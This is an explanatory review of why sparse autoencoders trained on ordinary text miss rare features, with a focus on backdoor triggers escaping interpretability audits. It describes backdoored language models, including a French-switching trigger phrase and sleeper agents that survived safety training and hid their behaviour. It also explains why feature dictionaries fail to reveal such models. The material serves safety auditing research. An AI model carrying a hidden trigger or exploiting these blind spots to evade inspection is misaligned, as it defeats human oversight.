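# Rare and backdoor features missed by sparse autoencoders trained on typical data

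## What sparse autoencoders do, and what it means for one to miss a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into recurring parts that a person can inspect. Safety researchers hope to use the list of parts as an inventory. If a model contains something dangerous, such as a hidden behaviour or detailed knowledge of weapons, it should appear on the list. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary text tends to have entries for things that are common in that text, and dangerous things mostly aren't.

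### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. We can treat this list as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. Any information the model has computed about the token by that layer, such as that it belongs to a French sentence or ends a physicist's name, must be encoded in that vector.

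Reading the vector one number, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers mostly look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature is a property or concept that the model represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction. The vector for a token is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present.

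The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in tiny networks that had to represent five features with only two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but packed in more along overlapping directions when the features were mostly absent.

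*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why features that are usually absent can share storage. Two features are each present independently with probability *p*, and there is only one number to store them in. The first feature pushes the number to +1 and the second pushes it to −1. You can tell from the number which feature is present unless both are, because then they cancel out and it looks as if neither is. This happens with probability *p*². If each feature is present in one input in 100, the scheme fails on one input in 10,000, whereas using the number only for the first feature and ignoring the second would fail on one in 100.

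The rarer features are, the less a model loses by storing them on top of one another, so we should expect models to hold a great many rare ones. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, noting that language models contain information about several of them, though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Recovering the features from a vector means finding the few directions that add up to it, from a list with more directions than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues note that this is possible only because few features are present at once, and that solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder finds an approximate solution that takes little computation. The equations below follow Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied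 the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model.

The first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Each $f_i$ is the activation of one unit, or latent. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a latent stays off unless the activation points far enough its way. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents that are on:

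$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\right]$$

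The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent in proportion to how strongly it is active, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise avoid it by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Training uses no labels. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the tokens in the dictionary's own training data, so a feature that never occurs in that data does not affect the result.

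Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below that threshold to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token. Like many papers, theirs calls these units "features", but Shi and colleagues reasonably prefer "latents", because the method is meant to establish a match between the units and the model's own features. The firing frequency of a latent or a feature is the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent counts as dead if it fires on no token of a fixed test sample.

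### The hope of a complete list

It is hard to show that a model will *never* do something, because testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to test. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a complete list of features would offer another way, since one could then make claims about all of them and perhaps catch safety problems that no one had thought to look for. They expected the list to have some unpleasant entries, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception, so the useful claim would be something like "none of the deception features takes part in these computations". Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, connected the same idea to claims such as "a model will never lie", but called it vague and highly speculative. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a plan to list every feature and check each for safety relies on a strong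 version of the idea that models are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue.

Even if the premise holds, the claim is about all the features, so one missing feature could disprove it. A list of 99% of the features supports a claim about only that 99%. If the missing 1% were a random sample, an auditor could extrapolate from the rest. But the missing features are unlikely to be random, because a sparse autoencoder can learn the features that are frequent in its data and miss the concepts that are rare there, as *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) points out.

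The missing share is probably far larger than 1%. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah observed that a dictionary with about 13 million resolved features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has perhaps a hundred such places, this suggests that the model has at least a hundred times more features, all of them rarer. Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features.

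Most of those absent entries, such as one for a coffee shop, would not undermine a safety case, but a missing entry for a backdoor could. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, and whoever plants it will want a trigger that testers are unlikely to find by chance. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on image models in 2017. It studies a harmless case in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. When the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" are added to an English prompt, the model continues in French.

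The current safety worry goes back to the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training meant to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, and so better at hiding the behaviour. A trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that precede a conversation. A model like that passes ordinary safety evaluations, so people want to examine its internals instead.

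### Four ways to miss a feature

"The dictionary missed it" can mean several things, and they call for different fixes.

In the mildest case, the feature has no latent of its own, but several latents together represent it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify it. The reconstruction preserves the information, but an auditor reading the list of latents will find no entry for the city. An auditor who already suspects New York City can check that combination, but one looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which combination to check, and a dictionary of a million latents has about half a trillion pairs.

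Worse, the signal may fall into the reconstruction error, the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The model can still use whatever is in there, but no latent or set of latents stands for it. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector. The unpredictable remainder held fewer features that the dictionary had yet to learn, which suggests that many of the missing ones sit in the predictable part. ("Dark matter" is a slippery phrase here. Engels and Smith use it for the error, and Olah for the rare features themselves.)

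The size of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it misses. Shi and colleagues explain that some of the error arises because the sparsity penalty shrinks latent activations, so the dictionary under-reconstructs even the directions it gets right. Even when the error is small, the dictionary can miss features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models, up to 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs that direction well will explain close to 100% of the variance, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. The paper reports that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance overall while failing to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction, and a rare feature could easily be in that unexplained 33%.

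An auditor can also overlook a backdoor latent that the dictionary does contain. Latents come without labels, so researchers usually work out what one represents by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly. If none of those passages contains the trigger, the backdoor latent will seem inactive, or researchers will label it based on unrelated text that activates it weakly. The fault is in the inspection data, not the dictionary, so running the same dictionary over different text could fix the problem, but it is hard to know which text to use.

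Finally, a dictionary may miss a feature because the feature never occurred in its training data. When the feature does appear later, its signal ends up either in a mixture of latents that learned to represent other things or in the error. Running the same dictionary over more text will not create the missing latent. The dictionary has to be retrained, or another one trained, on data that contains the feature.

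A sparse autoencoder can still work on some kinds of input that were missing from its training data, however. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs only on text, without images or conversations in the format that the finished model uses, yet some of the latents responded sensibly to both. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fired on pictures of the bridge. The feature was common in the training text, and only the form of the input was new. A backdoor feature may not be learned this way, because the link between the trigger words and the behaviour may not exist anywhere outside the backdoor examples.

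### Rare, absent, and in whose data

If a feature occurs once in ten million tokens, a training run that is ten times longer will contain about ten times as many examples of it. But if the corpus never contains a backdoor's trigger, more of the same text won't provide any examples. Using a larger dictionary and more of the same text may therefore help a sparse autoencoder learn rare features, but is very unlikely to help it learn features that are absent from the training data.

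A feature can also be rare in either of two datasets, the model's training data or the dictionary's. Rarity in the model's data affects whether the model learns the feature at all. Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on Apertus, another family of language models, whose training text included a planted trigger for answering in German. The trigger appeared in just 50 conversations, each repeated twice, and the released models did not respond to it reliably, plausibly because there were so few examples. If the model never formed a feature, its absence from the dictionary is not a fault in the dictionary. Rarity in the dictionary's data affects whether the dictionary picks up a feature that the model does have.

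For ordinary concepts, it is hard to separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the model's training data from that of its frequency in the dictionary's. Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries tended to have latents for concepts that were common in the training text and to lack them for rare ones. But they had trained the dictionaries on a mixture much like Claude's own training data, so they could not tell which frequency mattered. The two frequencies can easily differ for a backdoor, because an attacker gives the model enough examples to learn from and an auditor then trains a dictionary on public text that has none.

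In the Gaperon experiments, Antoun and colleagues isolate the effect of the dictionary's training data by keeping the model fixed and varying only that data. The standard mixture matches the model's own training data, and about 0.02% of its examples, or one in 5,000, contain a trigger. An enriched mixture raises that to about 1%, and a third version has no triggers. Even at 0.02%, the triggers are more common than the obscure people and coffee shops above, so "rare" here is still fairly common relative to what a large model knows. Only the version without triggers resembles a real audit, because an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot put it in the training data.

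## Why the training objective neglects rare features: theory and synthetic data

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder is an average over tokens, so a feature affects it in proportion to how often the feature occurs. The simplest case shows that learning a very rare feature can still lower the loss, and that sparse autoencoders miss rare features for reasons other than a lack of benefit.

### What a latent for a rare feature saves

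Consider one feature in isolation. A token contains it with probability $p$, and when it does, the feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation, always in the same direction. No other feature overlaps with that direction. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, the reconstruction misses this vector entirely, which costs $a^2$ in squared error. With a latent of unit length that points the right way and activates at strength $f$, the loss on the same token is

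$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

The penalty weighted by $\lambda$ is known as an L1 penalty because it adds up the sizes of the activations. The loss is smallest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a-\lambda^2/4$. Subtracting that from $a^2$ leaves a saving of $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ on each token that contains the feature, so the average saving over all tokens is

$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

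The formula applies when $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. In that case, the best activation is $\lambda/2$ below the feature's true strength, which is the shrinkage that Shi and colleagues describe. For a weaker feature, the best activation is zero, so the latent does not reduce the loss.

The frequency $p$ scales the saving but does not appear in the condition $a>\lambda/2$, so rarity alone never stops a latent from lowering the loss. The penalty applies only on tokens where the latent fires, so $p$ scales the penalty and the improvement in reconstruction equally. This may be surprising, because people often describe the penalty as a kind of rationing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025), for example, says that it creates competition in which features have to justify their activation by improving the reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder has no $\lambda$,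 but a latent for a rare feature still improves the reconstruction only on the tokens that contain the feature, so the saving is again proportional to $p$.

The isolated case is favourable, because in superposition other features partly overlap with the direction and can switch the latent on when its own feature is absent. If $p$ is one in a million and the latent fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, it has ten false activations for every true one, and the loss they add could easily exceed the loss the true ones remove. Training can avoid this by raising the latent's threshold, but the latent then misses weak instances of the feature.

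Still, we should expect an autoencoder with unlimited latents, data and training time to learn most features that are strong enough, however rare, but real training runs are limited in all three.

### Competition for a limited number of latents

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so what matters is whether a latent saves more on a rare feature than it would elsewhere. Suppose the dictionary already represents a common feature, present on one token in 100, but with a remaining error of $0.1a$. An extra latent could remove that error. Leaving the penalty aside, it would save

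$$0.01\times(0.1a)^2=10^{-4}a^2$$

A latent for a completely unrepresented feature of the same strength, present on one token in a million, would save

$$10^{-6}\times a^2=10^{-6}a^2$$

The small refinement is worth 100 times as much as the new feature. The two are worth the same only once the common feature's remaining error falls to $0.01a$, or 1% of its strength. So a dictionary can use many latents for increasingly fine versions of common concepts before a latent for the rare one is worth more.

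The saving depends more steeply on a feature's strength than on its frequency, because it grows with the square of $a$. In this example, a rare feature ten times as strong would match the refinement. A backdoor that changes the activations by a very large amount therefore has a better chance of getting a latent than its frequency suggests, if it occurs in the training data.

### Slow learning and too few examples

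Even if a latent is available, training has to find the right direction for it. The gradient of the loss is also an average over tokens, so a feature's contribution to it is proportional to $p$. A ReLU latent receives a gradient only from tokens on which it is active, so some latent must already happen to fire on the rare feature before training can turn it towards that feature. The other tokens on which that latent fires pull it towards the features they contain.

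Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained dictionaries for two small language models on 500 million tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096. In such a run, a feature present on one token in 100 would appear about 41 times per batch, while a feature present on one token in a million would appear about once every 244 batches, or about 500 times in the whole run. Most autoencoders use the Adam optimizer, which offsets some of this imbalance by rescaling updates according to the recent size of the gradients. Natural-gradient learning rules aim to offset more of it.

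No learning rule can make up for having almost no examples. In the same 500 million tokens, a feature that occurs on average once per billion tokens has a 61% chance of never appearing. If it appears once, the activation also contains dozens of other features, and that one vector doesn't show which part belongs to the rare feature. Separating it from the others takes several examples in different contexts.

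When $p$ is exactly zero, as in the trigger-free mixture of the Gaperon experiments, the saving and the gradient are both zero, so any latent that fits the feature does so by accident. Giving extra weight to rare examples cannot help, because the weight multiplies zero.

### When extra latents go to common features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn the competition for latents into a general model, which they adapt from Ari Brill's work on how neural networks improve with size. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ the number of latents that represent it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains when it is present. Training then amounts to dividing up $N$ latents so as to minimize

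$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i n_i=N$$

The model assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that the features lie at right angles, so the total loss is the sum of the features' individual losses. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that features in superposition violate the second assumption.

In the simplest version, each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. One latent reduces a feature's loss from 1 to $\lambda$, and a second latent adds nothing. The saving is $p_i(1-\lambda)$, which is the earlier formula with $a=1$, apart from a small term, $p_i\lambda^2/4$, from shrinkage. The best allocation gives one latent each to the $N$ most frequent features and none to the rest. This predicts a frequency cutoff like the one Templeton and colleagues measured in Claude 3 Sonnet.

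How far each added latent moves the cutoff depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law, in which the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, reaching features that are ten times rarer takes about 4.6 times as many latents. In this version, rare features are missed only because there are too few latents, and each new latent reaches the next most common feature.

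Curved features could break that pattern. Some concepts need more than one direction. Days of the week, for instance, can be arranged around a circle in a two-dimensional space. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a feature manifold. They trained L1-penalized autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each one covered a shorter arc. The extra latents do not correspond to new concepts, but if the circle is common enough, adding one can reduce the loss more than adding a latent for an undiscovered feature.

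Now suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep bringing small improvements for a long time. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger would represent only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can use up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the curved one.

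Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries, and their experiments give a good reason to doubt it. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, which is in the range that causes the problem. But every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength. When they let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, which is more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoder used those latents as a set of axes.

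They inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequencies fall off in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$. Taken at face value, that makes $\alpha$ negative, which would mean that tiling is not a problem. The firing frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features. More directly, heavy tiling should leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope. Tiling is probably not the main reason that rare features go missing, though it could make the shortage of latents worse.

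### Absorption: latents that miss special cases

A dictionary can have a latent for a general concept and still miss some instances of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to the sparsity penalty. Their main example is a dictionary with one latent for words starting with "S" and another for the word "short". If the two features are at right angles and both have strength 1, firing both latents on "short" incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions could represent both with an activation of about 1.41, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. So training tends to build the first letter into the "short" latent and stop the general latent from firing on that word, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

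Researchers reproduced absorption with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The latent's direction was still correct, so comparing directions alone would not have revealed this failure. In language models, the researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

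A latent that appears to represent deception in general could therefore fail to activate on one particular kind of deception. A more specific latent would carry that information instead, but an auditor might not think to check it. A feature too rare to have its own latent cannot absorb a general one. As dictionaries grow, however, more special cases get latents, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Adding latents to catch rare features can therefore make the general latents less reliable.

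### Recovery of known features

Checking these claims requires knowing which features an autoencoder should have found. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and the usual quality scores are a poor substitute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared normal dictionaries for language models with versions whose latents had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well individual latents matched labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72). Researchers therefore also train autoencoders on artificial activations, made by adding up known directions, and compare what the autoencoder learns with those directions.

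*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset of this kind. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies that follow a power law from 0.4 down to 0.0005. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

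No design recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a detector is right when it fires with what share of the true cases it catches. The best design averaged about 0.88. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations with labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features better than the dictionaries did.

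It is less clear what happens to the other 12,288 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same dataset and assumes that a dictionary of 4,096 latents covers roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This matches the simple version of Michaud and colleagues' model, but the test does not measure it. The real boundary is probably blurrier because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, an autoencoder with too few latents tends to mix several features into one latent. A lack of examples cannot explain the missing features, since training used 200 million samples and even a feature with a frequency of 0.0005 would occur about 100,000 times.

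Korznikov and colleagues measured how feature recovery varies with frequency. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the dictionary one latent per feature. The frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, and the long tail of rare ones had no matching latents.

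Feature frequencies help explain how a dictionary can reconstruct so much while missing most features. If TopK recovered features strictly in order of frequency, its 43% would include those that occur in at least about one sample in 1,100. The remaining 57% would account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences, so missing all of them would hardly change the reconstruction score.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which all the features were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so its drop to 43% with uneven frequencies is good evidence that the unevenness does harm. The other three designs recovered almost nothing even with equal frequencies, so rarity alone can't explain their poor results on the rare features. One of them, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents per batch rather than per sample, found 3 of the 3,200 features.

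Choi and colleagues varied the imbalance and the number of features separately. They used 768 dimensions, an average of 60 active features per sample, and dictionaries with as many latents as features. In their data, the frequency of the feature with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-s}$, so all features are equally common when $s=0$, and the imbalance grows with $s$. The table gives the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

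| Design | Number of features | $s=0$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.7$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.702 | 0.334 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.755 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.437 | 0.270 | 0.167 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.354 | 0.356 |

With 3,072 features, recovery gets steadily worse as the frequencies become more uneven. Even the least common features are not very rare. At $s=1$, the rarest occurs in about one sample in 440, or more than 2,000 times in the million samples. The ReLU result at that setting probably overstates the effect, because the dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would have, so the problem was with the whole dictionary and not just its least common features. TopK's decline to 0.755 is a better guide to the effect of uneven frequencies.

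With 12,288 features, both designs do badly even when all features are equally common. TopK does slightly better when frequencies are uneven, plausibly because the most common features then occur more often and are easier to learn. Imbalance therefore doesn't always hurt average performance, but the average can improve while rare features remain unlearned.

The same paper has the strongest evidence that rare features are learnable in principle. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder, which computes all latent activations in one step, with a separate search for the best activations for each sample. They also corrected for shrinkage and discouraged latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and imbalance. That fits the derivation above, in which a latent for a rare feature always lowers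 the loss by some amount. When there are enough latents and examples, much of the failure to learn rare features seems to come from the method used to find a solution in standard autoencoders.

The method requires more computation, and these tests gave it one latent per feature, which no dictionary for a large language model has. More elaborate encoders can also recover features less well when latents are scarce. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an encoder that picks latents one at a time, based on the part of the activation still unexplained. It reconstructed the activations better than the other designs but matched the true features less well, apparently by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

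### Failure without rarity

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an even more thorough failure. Plascencia ran an experiment proposed in a research agenda by Lionel Levine, which asks when an autoencoder recovers a known set of features and when it merges related ones. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Most occurred in one sample in 32, but "nested" features, which occurred only alongside a particular partner, appeared in only one in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty, covering ten of the 165 proposed combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size.

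None of the 200 runs recovered all the features, and none merged a nested pair. Only 0.42% of the features had a closely matching latent of their own, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations differently, with 10 to 28 times as much of the dictionary active as in the true solution. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the length of training at one setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs, covering all 165 combinations with a more usual training procedure, also produced no full recoveries or merges.

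Recovering all 256 features is a strict test, but the failure was broad, since only a tiny share of features were matched individually. The experiment is weaker evidence about rarity, because recovery failed even in the runs without nesting, where every feature was equally common. Increasing the nesting made some features both rarer and more dependent on others, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects, as Plascencia notes. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents made more difference, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at one setting.

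The absence of merging also complicates the account of absorption. Chanin and colleagues easily produced absorption with four orthogonal features, but Plascencia's autoencoders did not align with the features well enough to merge them. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries for real language models, which is stronger evidence that it matters.

### What synthetic data cannot show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when the features are straight directions by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real language model. That is reasonable only if the artificial data is no harder than real data, and nobody knows whether it is, because the number of features in a language model, their frequencies and the ways they occur together are all unknown. In Choi and colleagues' table, the same TopK design scores anywhere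 from 0.98 to 0.18 depending on how such properties are set.

Good results on synthetic data would not guarantee success either. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design can find only concepts whose geometry suits it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent divides the space with a flat boundary, so it cannot pick out a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, and does poorly when some concepts need many more dimensions than others. In experiments with clusters of artificial points, the standard designs failed in these ways. A dictionary could therefore miss a backdoor because of its geometry, however often the trigger appeared in the training data.

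The features in these datasets are also much more frequent than those that matter most to an auditor. The rarest features in Korznikov and colleagues' data occur about once in 300,000 samples, and those in the other datasets are far more common. Every feature has some chance of appearing, so none of the experiments covers a trigger that is absent from the training data.

The synthetic-data experiments also don't show how strong a backdoor feature would be, since the artificial features mostly have similar strengths. Estimating that strength requires a real model with a backdoor.

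## Which concepts trained dictionaries contain, and how size changes this

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published what is still the fullest survey of a real dictionary's contents. They checked whether ordinary things, such as cities and chemical elements, had latents of their own. Whether a thing had one depended on how often its name appears in text and on how many working latents the dictionary has. Later work found, however, that many of the latents in a larger dictionary do not represent new concepts, and that two training runs can produce quite different sets of latents.

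### Searching Claude 3 Sonnet for known concepts

The three dictionaries all cover the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest has about 34 million latents, too many to read through, so the team searched for particular concepts. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while the same explanation with "especially" just passed.

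Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest dictionary, the search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search would have missed latents that ranked sixth or lower, or that had vague explanations.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, the team took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements almost always had a latent if they appeared often, but not if they appeared rarely or never. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was similar in all four categories.

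### The frequency rule

A concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents. $N$ excludes dead latents, which made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest.

| Total latents | Alive latents (approx.) | Frequency that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
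| 4 million | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The cutoff is gradual, so some concepts above it have no latent and some below it have one. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the results for all three dictionaries fell roughly on one S-shaped curve.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, which says that the *n*-th most common item in a collection is often about $1/n$ as common as the first. If a dictionary with *N* latents has one for each of the *N* most common concepts, the least common of these has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. This would explain why the cutoff falls as the dictionary grows, but not why it is so close to $1/N$ itself, because the cutoff also depends on how common the most common concept is.

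The measured firing frequencies of latents only partly follow Zipf's law. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the latents of three TopK dictionaries by firing frequency and found that the frequency of the $n$th latent fell roughly as $1/n^s$, with $s$ between 1.0 and 1.2, before dropping much faster among the rarest latents. If concepts follow the same curve, a dictionary needs $10^{1/s}$ times as many latents to reach concepts ten times rarer, which is about 7 times as many if $s$ is 1.2 and 10 times as many if $s$ is 1.

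### What a one-in-a-billion concept would cost

Templeton and colleagues apply the rule to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and conclude that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to include one for that concept. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both with the same length $D$ as the model's activation vector, so a dictionary with $N$ latents has about $2DN$ parameters.

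Anthropic has not published $D$ for Claude 3 Sonnet, but *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduces a collection of dictionaries for the Qwen language models, gives a figure of 4,096 for Qwen3-8B. At that width, a billion latents would take

$$2\times 4{,}096\times 10^9\approx 8.2\times 10^{12}$$

parameters, or about 1,000 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model itself. The weights would fill about 16 terabytes at two bytes each, and this dictionary would cover only one layer. If 65% of the latents died, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, it would have to be almost three times bigger.

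The training data must also contain enough examples of a concept for the dictionary to learn it. Nobody knows how many examples are enough, but for a concept that appears once per billion tokens, 100 examples would take 100 billion tokens and 1,000 would take a trillion. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so enough text exists, but collecting the activations would require running the model on all of it.

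If each concept needs a fixed number of examples, training data has to grow in proportion to $N$. Training computation grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, and therefore with $N^2$. A billion alive latents is about 83 times as many as 12 million, so training would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

The dictionary size and training length that give the lowest average loss for a given amount of compute can be a bad choice for an auditor, because they may provide too little training data for rare concepts. In the range that Templeton and colleagues tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. They used this kind of analysis to choose the length of their largest run. If the rarest concepts that a dictionary with $N$ latents can learn have a frequency of about $1/N$, they appear about $T/N$ times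 in $T$ training tokens. When $N$ grows faster than $T$, each larger dictionary is therefore trained on fewer examples of these rarest concepts.

### Dark matter, and whether better methods could reach it

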